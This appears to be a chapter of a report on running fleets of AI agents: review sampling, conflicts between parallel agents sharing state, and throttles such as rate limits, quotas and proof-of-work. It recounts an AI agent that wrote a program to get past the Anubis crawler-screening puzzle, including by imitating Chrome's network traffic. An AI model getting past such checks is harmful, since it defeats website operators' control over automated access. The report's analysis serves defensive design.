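Random sampling covers the cases that nobody thought to call risky. A 5% sample catches any particular error only one time in 20, so it is nearly useless against the scattered fleet's ten errors a day. It is much better at finding a fault that many copies share, because every repetition is another chance to catch it. With a 5% sample, the reviewers find the first wrong refund after about 20 on average, and there is a 95% chance that they find one within the first 58. For a fault that spoils 1% of refunds:

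| Share of refunds reviewed | Reviewers needed | Wrong refunds up to the first one found | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,167 | 1 | Immediate |
| 5% | 208 | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 42 | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1,000 | 2.4 hours |

These times assume that reviewers work in shifts around the clock, check each sampled refund at once and recognise every error. They can review refunds after payment, so customers don't have to wait. Even the smallest sample would limit the bunched fleet's bad day to a few hours if every wrong refund were as obvious as those in this example. Rarer faults take longer to find: if a fault affects one refund in 10,000, reviewers checking a 0.1% sample find it after ten days on average.

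A second automated checker can also screen the alerts before people see them. If it independently clears 99% of the first checker's false alarms, 100 remain alongside the ten real errors. One person can review these 110 alerts in under four hours, and one in 11 is real. If the two checkers tend to misjudge the same unusual refunds, the second may clear only half of the false alarms, leaving 5,000 a day, enough work for 21 people. The second checker may also clear some real errors, so the retailer should have people review a small random sample of what it clears.

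The last option is to limit how much work reaches the reviewers. Curl's attempts show how hard this is when strangers can submit work freely. Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. He rejected a submission fee because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and the fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

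The team then closed its inbox for all of July 2026. The rules for registering vulnerabilities required it to answer some critical reports within 72 hours, but no such case arose. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the result was "fine", though he could not yet tell whether attackers had gained from the delay. The break let the team rest and return to neglected work, but it did not reduce the flow of reports for long, and by late October Stenberg saw no end to them.

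The retailer has more control, because it decides how many copies of the refund agent to run. Ten reviewers can handle 2,400 refunds a day, so if 1% of refunds need approval, the agents can settle 240,000 a day. To settle a million a day with the same ten reviewers, the retailer would have to lower the share that needs approval to about one refund in 400.

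## Conflicts between parallel agents that share state

Agents that work at the same time on shared state can make errors that exist only in the combination of their actions. Shared state is data that more than one agent can read and change, such as a file, a database, a bank account or a budget. If two refunds are wrong only in combination, reviewing them one at a time will not catch the error.

Suppose a customer has $100 of credit with the retailer and sends two complaints, one by email and one by chat, that each justify an $80 payment from that credit. Two copies of the refund agent pick up the complaints 20 seconds apart:

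| Time | Copy A | Copy B | Credit on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the credit: $100 | | $100 |
| 10:00:20 | | Reads the credit: $100 | $100 |
| 10:01:00 | Pays $80 and records $20 | | $20 |
| 10:01:20 | | Pays $80 and records $20 | $20 |

Each copy checked that the credit covered its payment, as its instructions required. Together they have overdrawn the account by $60, but the record still shows $20 that another copy could pay out. Engineers call this a lost update, because copy B's entry replaced copy A's. If each copy had told the database to subtract $80 instead of writing a new balance, the record would show −$60. The customer would still have the extra money, but staff could see the overdraft.

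If the copies had worked one after the other, the later one would have read $20 and refused to pay. Database engineers test correctness by checking whether a result is serializable, meaning that the agents could have produced it by working one at a time in some order. No order leads to two $80 payments, so the result is wrong even though neither copy broke a rule.

*S-Bus* (2026) defines this kind of conflict only by the agents' actions. Both agents read the same version of a record, then save changes based on it without reading it again. An earlier draft asked whether the final result was one the agents could validly have aimed for, but reviewers objected that there is no agreed way to decide this for ordinary text. The $100 limit gives the refunds a clear right answer, but two agents editing the same report might produce a muddled text without breaking any rule.

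### Races, stale reads, deadlocks and duplicated work

In a race condition, the result depends on which agent acts first. If one agent cancels an order while another prints its shipping label, a few seconds' difference determines whether the parcel ships.

A stale read happens when an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. For example, an agent might read that customers have 30 days to return goods, then refuse a refund on day 40 even though a manager extended the limit to 60 days while the agent was working.

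Engineers often prevent both problems with a lock, a marker that reserves a piece of data for one agent at a time. But locks can cause a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another forever. Suppose one copy is moving money from a customer's store credit to a gift card while another is moving money the other way. If the first has locked the store credit and the second has locked the gift card, neither can finish.

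Duplicated work happens when agents do the same job without knowing it. If a customer reports a broken lamp by email and by chat, two copies of an agent might each refund the full price.

Agents can also conflict without changing the same thing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a cluster, a group of machines that run services together. A bad update had put a faulty version of a program on three services. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, while another had to create a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version that service was running. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the other agent read the version before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version and would have received customers' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before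 the other started, the trial copy would have been sound. The repair agent saw the copy during a final check but judged it to be outside the task.

A common way to prevent conflicts is to give each agent its own files or services to change. That would not have helped here, because the agents already changed different things and the fault came from what they read.

### The chance of a collision

If 20 agents each pick one of 1,000 files at random to edit, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

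1 − (999/1000 × 998/1000 × … × 981/1000) ≈ 17%

The chance is this high because 20 agents form 190 pairs, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of clashing. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a clash is about 55% likely with 40 agents and almost certain with 100. If each of the 20 agents edits five files instead of one, the chance of a clash rises to about 99%.

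Copies of one model tend to choose the same files. If each of the 20 agents has a 10% chance of picking a particular settings file, there is a 61% chance that at least two pick it. Stale reads are much more common than clashing edits, because agents read many more files than they edit. If each agent reads 100 files and edits one, the average agent reads about two files that another agent is changing.

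Some collisions are harmless. For example, when two agents edit different lines of the same file, Git, the system most programmers use to combine their changes, usually merges the edits without trouble.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a race between two automated processes disrupted many of Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia. No AI was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into machine addresses. One Amazon program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines behind each name, and another, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect. Amazon runs three Enactors independently so that the work continues if one fails.

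Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor made the check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional name and overwrote the new plan with its old one. At about the same time, the second Enactor began its routine clean-up of plans that were many versions out of date and deleted the old plan that had just gone live, so DynamoDB's name no longer led to any machines. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying new plans, and staff had to repair the system by hand.

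The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but other services were affected until 2:20 p.m. Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

The slow Enactor's check had gone out of date by the time it mattered, like copy B's reading of the $100 credit. The extra Enactors protected Amazon against one kind of failure, but they also made this race condition possible.

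SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive at the network company Cisco, attributes the outage to two systems that each worked correctly. AWS's own description of the cause as a "latent defect" is more accurate, because a check repeated just before each change could have stopped the old plan, and engineers could find and fix that fault. The article also predicts more such failures as companies let agents manage their infrastructure, which is plausible.

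### Many coding agents on one project

Software companies have come closest to running a fleet of language-model agents that change the same data, by setting many coding agents to work on one program. Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once for about a week to build a web browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how an earlier arrangement failed. Agents with equal status chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents taking the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for it.

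Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's entry if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor finally succeeded with a hierarchy in which planning agents divided up the work and each worker completed one task in its own copy of the code, without dealing with other workers.

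Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that Cursor's agents peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, partly because Cursor tolerated errors. When it required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system because many agents tried to fix it at once and overwrote one another's work. Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady after Cursor relaxed the rule, but gives no figure, and recommends a final round of repairs before release.

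Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim and the second agent had to choose another task. The agents' changes often conflicted when merged, but they could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

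This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, because that was one enormous task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of Linux and giving the new compiler only a random selection of files, so that each agent ran into different bugs. He also writes that an agent usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, which helps to explain why they all worked on the same bug, since copies of a model are likely to agree on what is obvious.

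Both projects produced a lot of working code, so conflicts between agents don't always ruin a project. But both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and neither company ran the same project with a single agent or human programmers for comparison.

### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with single agents in controlled tests on 652 programming tasks. Each agent in a pair had to add one feature to the same program, working in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

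On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop may have happened simply because more features had to work. If each extra agent added a feature, and each feature had an 83% chance of working, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four even without any conflict. Coordination problems would account for the rest.

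Messages between agents reduced overlapping edits but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of tasks. In some pairs, both tasks require changes to the same code. In the others, the two pieces of code have to work together, for example by using the same name for a function. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, and three openly available models on all of them, each in two different agent programs. The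 success rates were:

| Arrangement | Same code, Opus 4.8 | Same code, open models | Linked code, Opus 4.8 | Linked code, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| Two at once, told about each other | 26% | 19% | 60% | 58% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 24% | 63% | 66% |

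Working in turn recovered most of the loss and used about as much computing as working in parallel, but the second agent has to wait for the first, and the last of a hundred agents would wait for 99. Even when agents took turns, the later one overwrote the earlier one's work in 23% of hand-offs where both tasks involved the same code. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made them overwrite more often, apparently because they compared the edits with their own instructions and removed them as mistakes.

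Both sets of tasks were designed to conflict. Mediratta and colleagues discarded any pair of tasks on the same code that a simple merge could solve. The results therefore show how badly agents handle conflicts, but not how often conflicts occur. In a large project, most pairs of tasks might be unrelated.

Some failures are also harder to notice than others. With Opus 4.8, most failures on the same code came from two changes that each worked alone but not together. Git refused to merge nearly all of these, so a programmer would have noticed. About half of the failures on linked code merged without warning and then broke because the two agents had chosen different names or data formats. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to look for failures of this kind. Payments have no merge step, so by the time the two refund copies conflict, the money has already been sent.

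### What makes language-model agents different

Ordinary programs can have all of these conflicts, as the AWS outage shows. Language-model agents are more exposed to them, partly because they are slow. Suppose 1,000 customers a day ask for the same refund twice, with the second request arriving at a random time within an hour of the first. If a conventional program takes a tenth of a second between checking the record and paying, the two requests overlap about once every 36 days. If a copy of the refund agent takes a minute, they overlap about 17 times a day. That is more than the fleet's average of ten errors a day, and testing one copy at a time would find none of these overlaps. For this reason, *Position* (2026) argues that many failures blamed on agents' poor teamwork are really failures to control simultaneous access to data.

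Agents also tend to keep relying on what they have read. Lyu and colleagues point out that a value stays in an agent's context, the text it works from, until something makes the agent look again. An agent that read a $100 balance at the start of a long task may still be planning around it an hour later. Agents often search whole folders, which makes it hard to know which information a plan depends on. According to Lyu and colleagues, *S-Bus* reconstructed what agents had read from their network traffic, but missed 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks.

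An ordinary program takes a lock every time its code requires one, but a language-model agent might not take one when instructed to, and Lin found that more instructions didn't help. A lock, like a stop switch, is safer outside the agents, in a database that rejects changes from any agent that doesn't hold the lock.

### Remedies and their costs

The agents at Cursor and Anthropic ended up working in separate copies of the code. This keeps them from disturbing one another mid-task, but postpones the conflict until someone merges the copies. Cursor tried having one agent check and merge everything, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Some shared state also can't be copied, such as the money that all the retailer's agents draw on, even if each agent has its own copy of the records.

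A lock that expires doesn't stay held when an agent crashes or forgets to release it. The retailer could let a copy reserve a customer's credit for two minutes. But if the copy takes three minutes, another copy can get the lock, read $100 and pay as well. A longer limit makes this less likely, but customers wait longer after a crash.

Expiry can also cause trouble at scale. Amazon's servers hold leases with the programs that manage them, and these leases work in a similar way. During the October outage, many leases ran out because renewing them depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB recovered, so many servers needed new leases at once that the requests timed out before the managers could finish them, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the managers, and restoring every lease took about three hours.

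Version checks let agents work without waiting for one another. Each record carries a version number, and the database accepts a change only if the number is still the one the agent read. Copies A and B would both read version 7. Copy A's payment would create version 8, and the database would reject copy B's, so copy B would lose its work and have to start again from the new balance.

Lyu and colleagues measured these costs on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, running each pair ten times with an inexpensive model:

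| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locks held until the task ends | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Version checks on everything the agent read | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run, and 1.83 times the computing cost |

The refund fleet can avoid most of this overhead because its rule is simple. The database can check the balance and subtract the money in one step that takes milliseconds, accepting an $80 deduction only if at least $80 remains. Each copy can think for as long as it needs beforehand, provided it pays only after the database accepts the deduction. This would not have prevented the faulty trial copy in the cluster, because nobody had written down a rule that the database could check.

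Request identifiers, such as the refund numbers that let a stopped fleet restart without paying anyone twice, make repeated actions harmless. Lyu and colleagues distinguish actions that an agent can safely repeat, such as setting a balance to $20, from those it cannot, such as adding a payment to a list. To stop a second payment for the broken lamp, the identifier has to come from the order and the item. If two copies of the agent each invented their own identifier, both payments would go through. The identifier must also be specific enough that a customer who bought two lamps and broke both can get two refunds. Identifiers would not stop the two $80 payments, because those are for different complaints.

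Compensating actions undo a change, for example by restoring a deleted file from a saved version. Lyu and colleagues combine them with the agents' own judgment. Their software ranks the agents before they start. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, the software notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected part. In the cluster example, the agent with the trial copy corrected one setting in about six seconds, whereas version checks made it redo about half a minute of work. Overall, the method was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work one at a time and used 1.15 times as much computing. In five runs out of 100, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. The researchers tested their own system, with only two agents at a time.

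The software can't undo actions such as payments, so it holds them back until every higher-priority agent has finished. Agents that mostly make payments would therefore gain little from working in parallel. If the retailer ranked all 10,000 copies together, most would spend the day waiting. To avoid this, it would have to rank only the copies dealing with the same customer, and there would rarely be more than two of those.

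## Rate limits, quotas, prices and proof-of-work

A database that checks the balance before each payment stops two agents from spending the same $100, but it doesn't limit how many valid requests agents can make, or how quickly. For that, operators use throttles, meaning any limit or requirement that slows automated action. The main ones are rate limits, quotas, prices and proof-of-work, which makes a client complete a calculation before it gets an answer. Unlike a stop switch or a circuit breaker, a throttle lets agents keep working, but more slowly or using more money or computation.

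### Rate limits

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Suppose a server gives each client a bucket that holds up to 100 tokens and gains 10 a second. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses or delays requests when the bucket is empty. Starting with a full bucket, a client can send at most 100 + 10t requests in t seconds, or 700 in the first minute. If it tries to send 20 a second, it runs out of tokens after ten seconds, because it uses ten more each second than it gains.

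A simpler limit of 600 requests per clock minute gives the same long-run rate but allows larger bursts. A client could send 600 requests in the last second of one minute and 600 more in the first second of the next. With the token bucket, it could send no more than 120 in those two seconds.

Limiting each copy does not limit the fleet as a whole. If each of the 10,000 refund agents has its own bucket, together they can send a million requests at once and 100,000 a second after that. The fleet normally settles about 12 refunds a second, so it could speed up more than 8,000-fold without any copy exceeding its limit. To limit the fleet, the retailer needs one bucket that all the copies share. If that bucket has a capacity of 100 and refills at 20 a second, the fleet could settle at most 1,300 refunds in any minute, compared with about 700 normally. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise limit model use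 across a customer's whole organisation, so a firm cannot get more capacity by starting more copies.

With a shared bucket, two copies could use the same token unless the system checks the count and subtracts the token in one step. A few faulty copies could also use up all the tokens by repeating a failed request, leaving none for the rest. The retailer can prevent this by also limiting each copy to one refund a minute, still far above the normal pace of one every 14 minutes. A hundred faulty copies would then use fewer than two of the 20 tokens added each second.

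A fleet-wide limit would have stopped something like Knight Capital's router, which made about 1,500 trades a second. It would not stop the errors caused by the new account-number format, because the fleet would make those wrong payments at its normal speed. To limit those, the retailer could add a separate bucket for payments to accounts that a customer has not used before, with a capacity of 100 and a refill of 60 an hour. Even if nobody noticed the fault, the fleet could then make at most 1,540 wrong payments that day, compared with 10,000 without the limit. The same limit would delay some correct refunds to customers who had changed banks. If recalls used the same tokens, recalling 10,000 payments would take about a week, so recalls need their own limit.

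### Quotas and the problem of identity

A quota caps total use over a longer period, such as 1,000 requests a day for each user. To enforce it, a website has to know which user sent each request. It can see the network address a request came from, but thousands of students at a university may share a few addresses, and one crawler's operator can rent thousands. It can also read the User-Agent, the label a program sends to identify itself, but any program can copy another's label.

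Quotas also give people a reason to pretend to be many users, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If opening an account costs one cent and each account gets 1,000 free requests a day, an operator can buy a million requests a day, indefinitely, for a single $10 payment. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) criticises CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, for usually checking a user only once, when the account is opened. It proposes repeated, timed challenges, so that keeping a hundred identities takes a hundred times as much effort as keeping one. This would make fake accounts harder to maintain, but honest users would have to keep solving challenges too. The scheme also needs tasks that AI systems can't do. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites tests of seven CAPTCHA-solving services and six agents in which challenge-based defences were "broadly ineffective".

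A more promising approach for honest operators is to let their agents sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, describe how in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The operator publishes a cryptographic key at a web address and signs every request with a matching secret key. A website fetches the published key, checks the signature, and can then limit, allow or block everything signed in that operator's name. If all 10,000 refund agents signed with the retailer's identity, a website could apply one limit to the whole fleet. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a card on which an operator can state its agents' purpose and how many requests to expect.

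A valid signature shows only that whoever controls the web address approved the key. It does not show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major write that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. The protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. It could still support quotas if websites made a known identity worth keeping, for example by allowing unknown operators 100 requests a day and operators with a year of good behaviour 10,000. The draft leaves such policies to the websites. It dates from September 2026 and is not yet a standard.

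*Clear Human Web* proposes instead that a person vouch for every client. The person's browser would present proof of this to each site that asked, and publishers would also prove that a person stood behind their sites. The design does not yet limit how many pseudonyms one person can hold, and doing so would require a new kind of digital wallet. Until then, someone with a hundred pseudonyms could claim a hundred quotas.

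### Prices

A price per request avoids much of the identity problem, because an operator who spreads its requests across a thousand accounts still pays the same total. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers for each page and refuse those that don't pay. At a tenth of a cent a page, copying a million pages would cost $1,000, while a reader's agent that fetched ten would cost its user one cent.

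AI companies charge most business customers by the amount of text their models process, but many individuals pay a fixed monthly fee. The fixed fee doesn't discourage heavy use, because each additional request is free. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly caps to its subscriptions after some customers ran Claude Code around the clock.

Prices also fail when nobody notices the charges in time. If a copy of an agent gets stuck repeating a request that costs a tenth of a cent, once a second for a weekend, the bill is about $173. If all 10,000 copies do the same, the bill is $1.7 million, and the firm may not find out until Monday. A spending limit that blocks further requests would prevent this. Even when everyone notices a price, it has little effect on errors whose cost falls on somebody else. For example, a fee of a tenth of a cent would not discourage a $50 payment to the wrong account.

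Stock exchanges can charge trading firms that place too many orders for each trade they complete. Trading programs often place and cancel many orders per trade, and the exchange has to process them all. European Union rules in force since 2018 require trading venues to be able to limit the ratio of orders to trades, and allow them to charge more for cancelled orders. If an exchange allows 100 free orders for each trade and charges one cent for every further order, a firm that places 100,000 orders and completes 100 trades pays $900. The fee discourages pointless orders, but it also affects firms that update their prices often so that other investors can always trade.

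### Auctions in place of a race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges should remove the reward for speed instead of charging for it. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If news makes a share worth $10.10 while somebody is still offering it at $10.01, the first buyer to reach the exchange makes nine cents. Firms therefore spend heavily to be slightly faster than one another, even though the news is public and the trade takes no special insight.

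Budish and his colleagues propose holding auctions at short, regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive during an interval and completes the matching ones at a single price. A trader then gains very little from being a millionth of a second faster. The seller usually has time to cancel the outdated offer, and if not, the buyers who saw the news bid against one another, which pushes the price towards $10.10.

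Batch auctions held ten times a second would not give people time to stop a crash. A feedback loop that needs 22 rounds of selling to run most of its course would do so in just over two seconds. Holding one auction a minute would stretch this to 22 minutes, but investors would have to wait longer for every trade.

The idea could work outside finance. If 50,000 agents try to buy concert tickets at nine o'clock, the seller could accept requests until ten and then draw lots. No agent would gain by arriving first or sending repeated requests, so the seller's website would receive far fewer requests at nine. But the seller would have to ensure that each person entered only once, which is the same identity problem that quotas have.

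### From junk mail to proof-of-work

Proof-of-work charges a client in computing time, so it needs neither money nor a known identity. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed it after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. The sender of an email would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. They required three properties:

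1. The puzzle takes a moderate amount of computing to solve.
2. Solving many puzzles costs about as much per puzzle as solving one.
3. Anyone can check a solution easily.

In the simplest version of the puzzle, the sender finds a square root in arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number. With a prime of the suggested size, this takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. Under the proposal, people could list friends whose messages needed no puzzle, and senders of legitimate bulk mail could pay a fee to use a mathematical shortcut.

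Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender combines the recipient's address and the date with a counter, and keeps changing the counter until the hash begins with enough zeros. The fastest known method is to try one value after another, but the recipient can check the result with one calculation. Computer scientists have also proposed such puzzles to protect servers. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes "client puzzles", in which a server sets aside resources for a new connection only after the client sends a correct solution.

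*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) made the main argument against using proof-of-work for email. The average computer at that time sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A spammer could run a computer for about $1 a day and might want to earn another $1 from it. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per message, as they had in the past, the computer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in that $2. Limiting it to 2,000 would require puzzles that take 43 seconds each. That limit is 33 times what the average user needs. But if spammers bought machines that solved puzzles four times as fast, the puzzles would have to be four times as hard, and the average computer could send only 500 messages a day, about eight times what its user needs.

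Spammers could also use other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton estimated that viruses might give spammers control of a million machines. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, a puzzle would then have to limit each machine to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds. That limit is only about four times what the average user sends.

In records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, roughly 1.6% sent more than four times the average number of emails in a day. The hourly figures were worse, because people often switch on a computer, send several emails and switch it off again. The proof-of-work scheme would have held up 5% or 13% of legitimate users, depending on which limit applied. Back objected that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only the first time they wrote to somebody. The reply was that this might well change the calculation but would add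 many complications (Laurie 2004, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*).

The gap between ordinary and abusive use is larger for websites than it was for email. If a reader opens ten pages a day and a crawler opens 100,000, the crawler has to do 10,000 times as much work. But that work still costs little. At one second of computing per request and an assumed $0.05 per core-hour, a million requests take about 278 core-hours and cost about $14. To raise the cost to $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per request, the puzzle would have to take 72 seconds on the crawler's server. A reader whose phone is ten times slower would then wait 12 minutes for a page, and the website would receive none of the money the crawler spent.

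### Anubis against crawlers

Despite these problems, proof-of-work has become popular with small websites since 2025. Xe Iaso, a programmer, found that her code-sharing server had restarted about 500 times in two days, according to Хакер's *Опенсорсный инструмент Anubis блокирует ИИ-скраперов* (2025) ("The open-source tool Anubis blocks AI scrapers"). Her logs showed Amazon's crawler opening every link. In January 2025 she released Anubis, a free proof-of-work program that screens a website's visitors. By July, people had downloaded it almost 200,000 times, and its users included the GNOME desktop project and UNESCO, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*.

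Anubis asks a visitor's browser to find a hash that begins with a set number of zeros. Help Net Security's *Anubis* (2025) explains that the browser then receives a token that lets it continue without solving another puzzle, and that site owners can choose how hard the puzzle is and which visitors must solve it.

The evidence that Anubis works comes mostly from site owners. A GNOME administrator reported in March 2025 that the project's site received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and that only about 3% got past the puzzle. An administrator of ScummVM, a project that keeps old adventure games playable, credits Anubis with rescuing its websites after a flood of requests used up all its server connections. These accounts make it plausible that Anubis stopped many crawlers in its first months, but they don't show how many people gave up at the puzzle or how many crawlers later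 returned with a solution.

Ormandy calculates in *Anubis* that the puzzle takes a crawler almost no computing time. By default, the hash must begin with four zeros in base 16, which takes 16^4, or 65,536, attempts on average. One of Google's free small servers can make about two million attempts a second, and one solution gives access to a site for a week. Ormandy roughly estimated the number of websites using Anubis from the 11,508 people who had bookmarked it on GitHub. The free server could earn a week's access to all of those sites in about six minutes.

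Defenders reply that many crawlers do not keep their tokens, so they must solve a puzzle for every page. Even then, Ormandy's server would need about 0.03 seconds a page, and a million pages would cost about 43 cents at the assumed price of computing. A crawler that does keep its token and copies 100,000 pages in a week makes less than one attempt per page on average, while somebody who opens a single page makes all 65,536. The puzzle meets Dwork and Naor's condition that solving many should bring no savings, but the reusable token lets a crawler use one solution for all its requests.

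Anubis therefore seems mainly to test whether a visitor can run JavaScript, as browsers do and many simple crawlers do not. Iaso describes the calculation as a way to prove that a visitor can. The notice that Anubis shows visitors, as on AK Press' *Making sure you're not a bot!*, calls it a "hack" meant to give the developers time to find better ways of recognising automated browsers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* similarly concludes from Anubis's documentation that proof-of-work should complement stronger methods such as fingerprinting, which identifies a program by small details of its behaviour.

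Agents can already get past Anubis's proof-of-work puzzle. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) describes asking an AI agent to read a Linux mailing list that uses Anubis. The agent wrote a program that solves the puzzle directly, opens a real browser if that fails, and imitates Chrome's network traffic. This is one programmer's experience, but he has published the program, so other people's agents can use it too.

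*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes a newer kind of puzzle that could cost agents more, because they have to solve it by reasoning with a language model, not by making cheap hash calculations. If a puzzle made the model write 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a price of $10 per million, each request would cost one cent, about 700 times as much as a one-second hash calculation, and a million requests would cost $10,000. But people without agents would need another way in, so the website would again have to tell them apart from programs.

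### Effects on volume, speed and correlation

Throttles mostly affect how many actions a fleet takes and how fast, not how closely its errors are correlated:

| Throttle | Number of actions | Speed | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on each copy | Grows with the number of copies | Grows with the number of copies | No effect |
| Rate limit on the fleet | Capped | Capped | No effect |
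| Quota | Capped for each identity | Not limited, since a client can use a day's quota in a minute | No effect |
| Price | Falls if requests are worth less than the price | Little effect | No effect |
| Batch auction | Less reason to send repeated orders | Little reward for being fastest | No effect |
| Proof-of-work | Falls slightly | Slower, especially on weak devices | No effect |

If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.001 and the retailer halves the number of refunds its fleet settles, the average falls from ten errors a day to five, and the standard deviation falls from 100 to 50. A bad day then has half as many errors, but it is just as large relative to the average, and the fleet does only half the work.

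To reduce the correlation, the retailer has to make the copies differ, for example by running them on different models or giving them different rules. In Kohli's simulations, varying the advisers' selling rules helped more than capping their trading. If the copies start using a new supplier's data at different hours, the retailer can notice the first errors before the other copies start, but each copy is still just as likely to misread the data.

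Some limits make copies of an agent act together. If every customer of a service gets a new quota at midnight, all the agents that ran out during the day may send their waiting requests at the same moment. The service can avoid this by renewing each customer's quota at a different time.

### Who bears the cost

Zakaria calls Anubis a "regressive tax", because a crawler can solve one puzzle and then fetch many pages, while a person waits each time they visit a new site. He estimates that the default puzzle takes about 1.3 milliseconds in a fast program but 130 in a browser, and that people wait one to five seconds, including the time to load the page. If people solved ten million puzzles a day and waited two seconds for each, they would together spend about 230 years waiting every year. He stresses that his figures are rough, and nobody knows how many puzzles people solve. If Anubis keeps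 a struggling site online, its readers may find two seconds worth the wait.

Anubis is harder to get past for people with old phones or text-only browsers, and some cannot get in at all because it requires JavaScript. Zakaria says it also affects people who use screen readers, which read pages aloud, but most screen readers work through ordinary browsers, so it probably affects fewer people than he implies. OpenAltFinder's *Anubis* warns that the default settings may also block the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, unless the site owner makes an exception.

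Prices are a bigger problem for researchers. A student who wants to study a million news articles could afford $14 of computing, but perhaps not $1,000 in fees, which a large AI company would barely notice. Signatures should be affordable for small operators, because publishing a key is much cheaper than buying a dedicated block of network addresses. But websites decide which identities to trust and may accept only a few well-known companies, so a student's crawler with a valid signature could still get the same quota as an unidentified one.

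Agents also help people who struggle to use some websites, such as a blind customer whose agent fills in a badly designed booking form. If the site blocks every agent, that customer loses access, while a determined scraper can still get in by imitating a browser. A limit of 20 bookings a day per customer, whether made by the customer or an agent, would not affect ordinary customers or their agents. The site would still have to check that each customer had only one account. It could do this by tying the limit to a payment card, but customers without a card would need another way to book.
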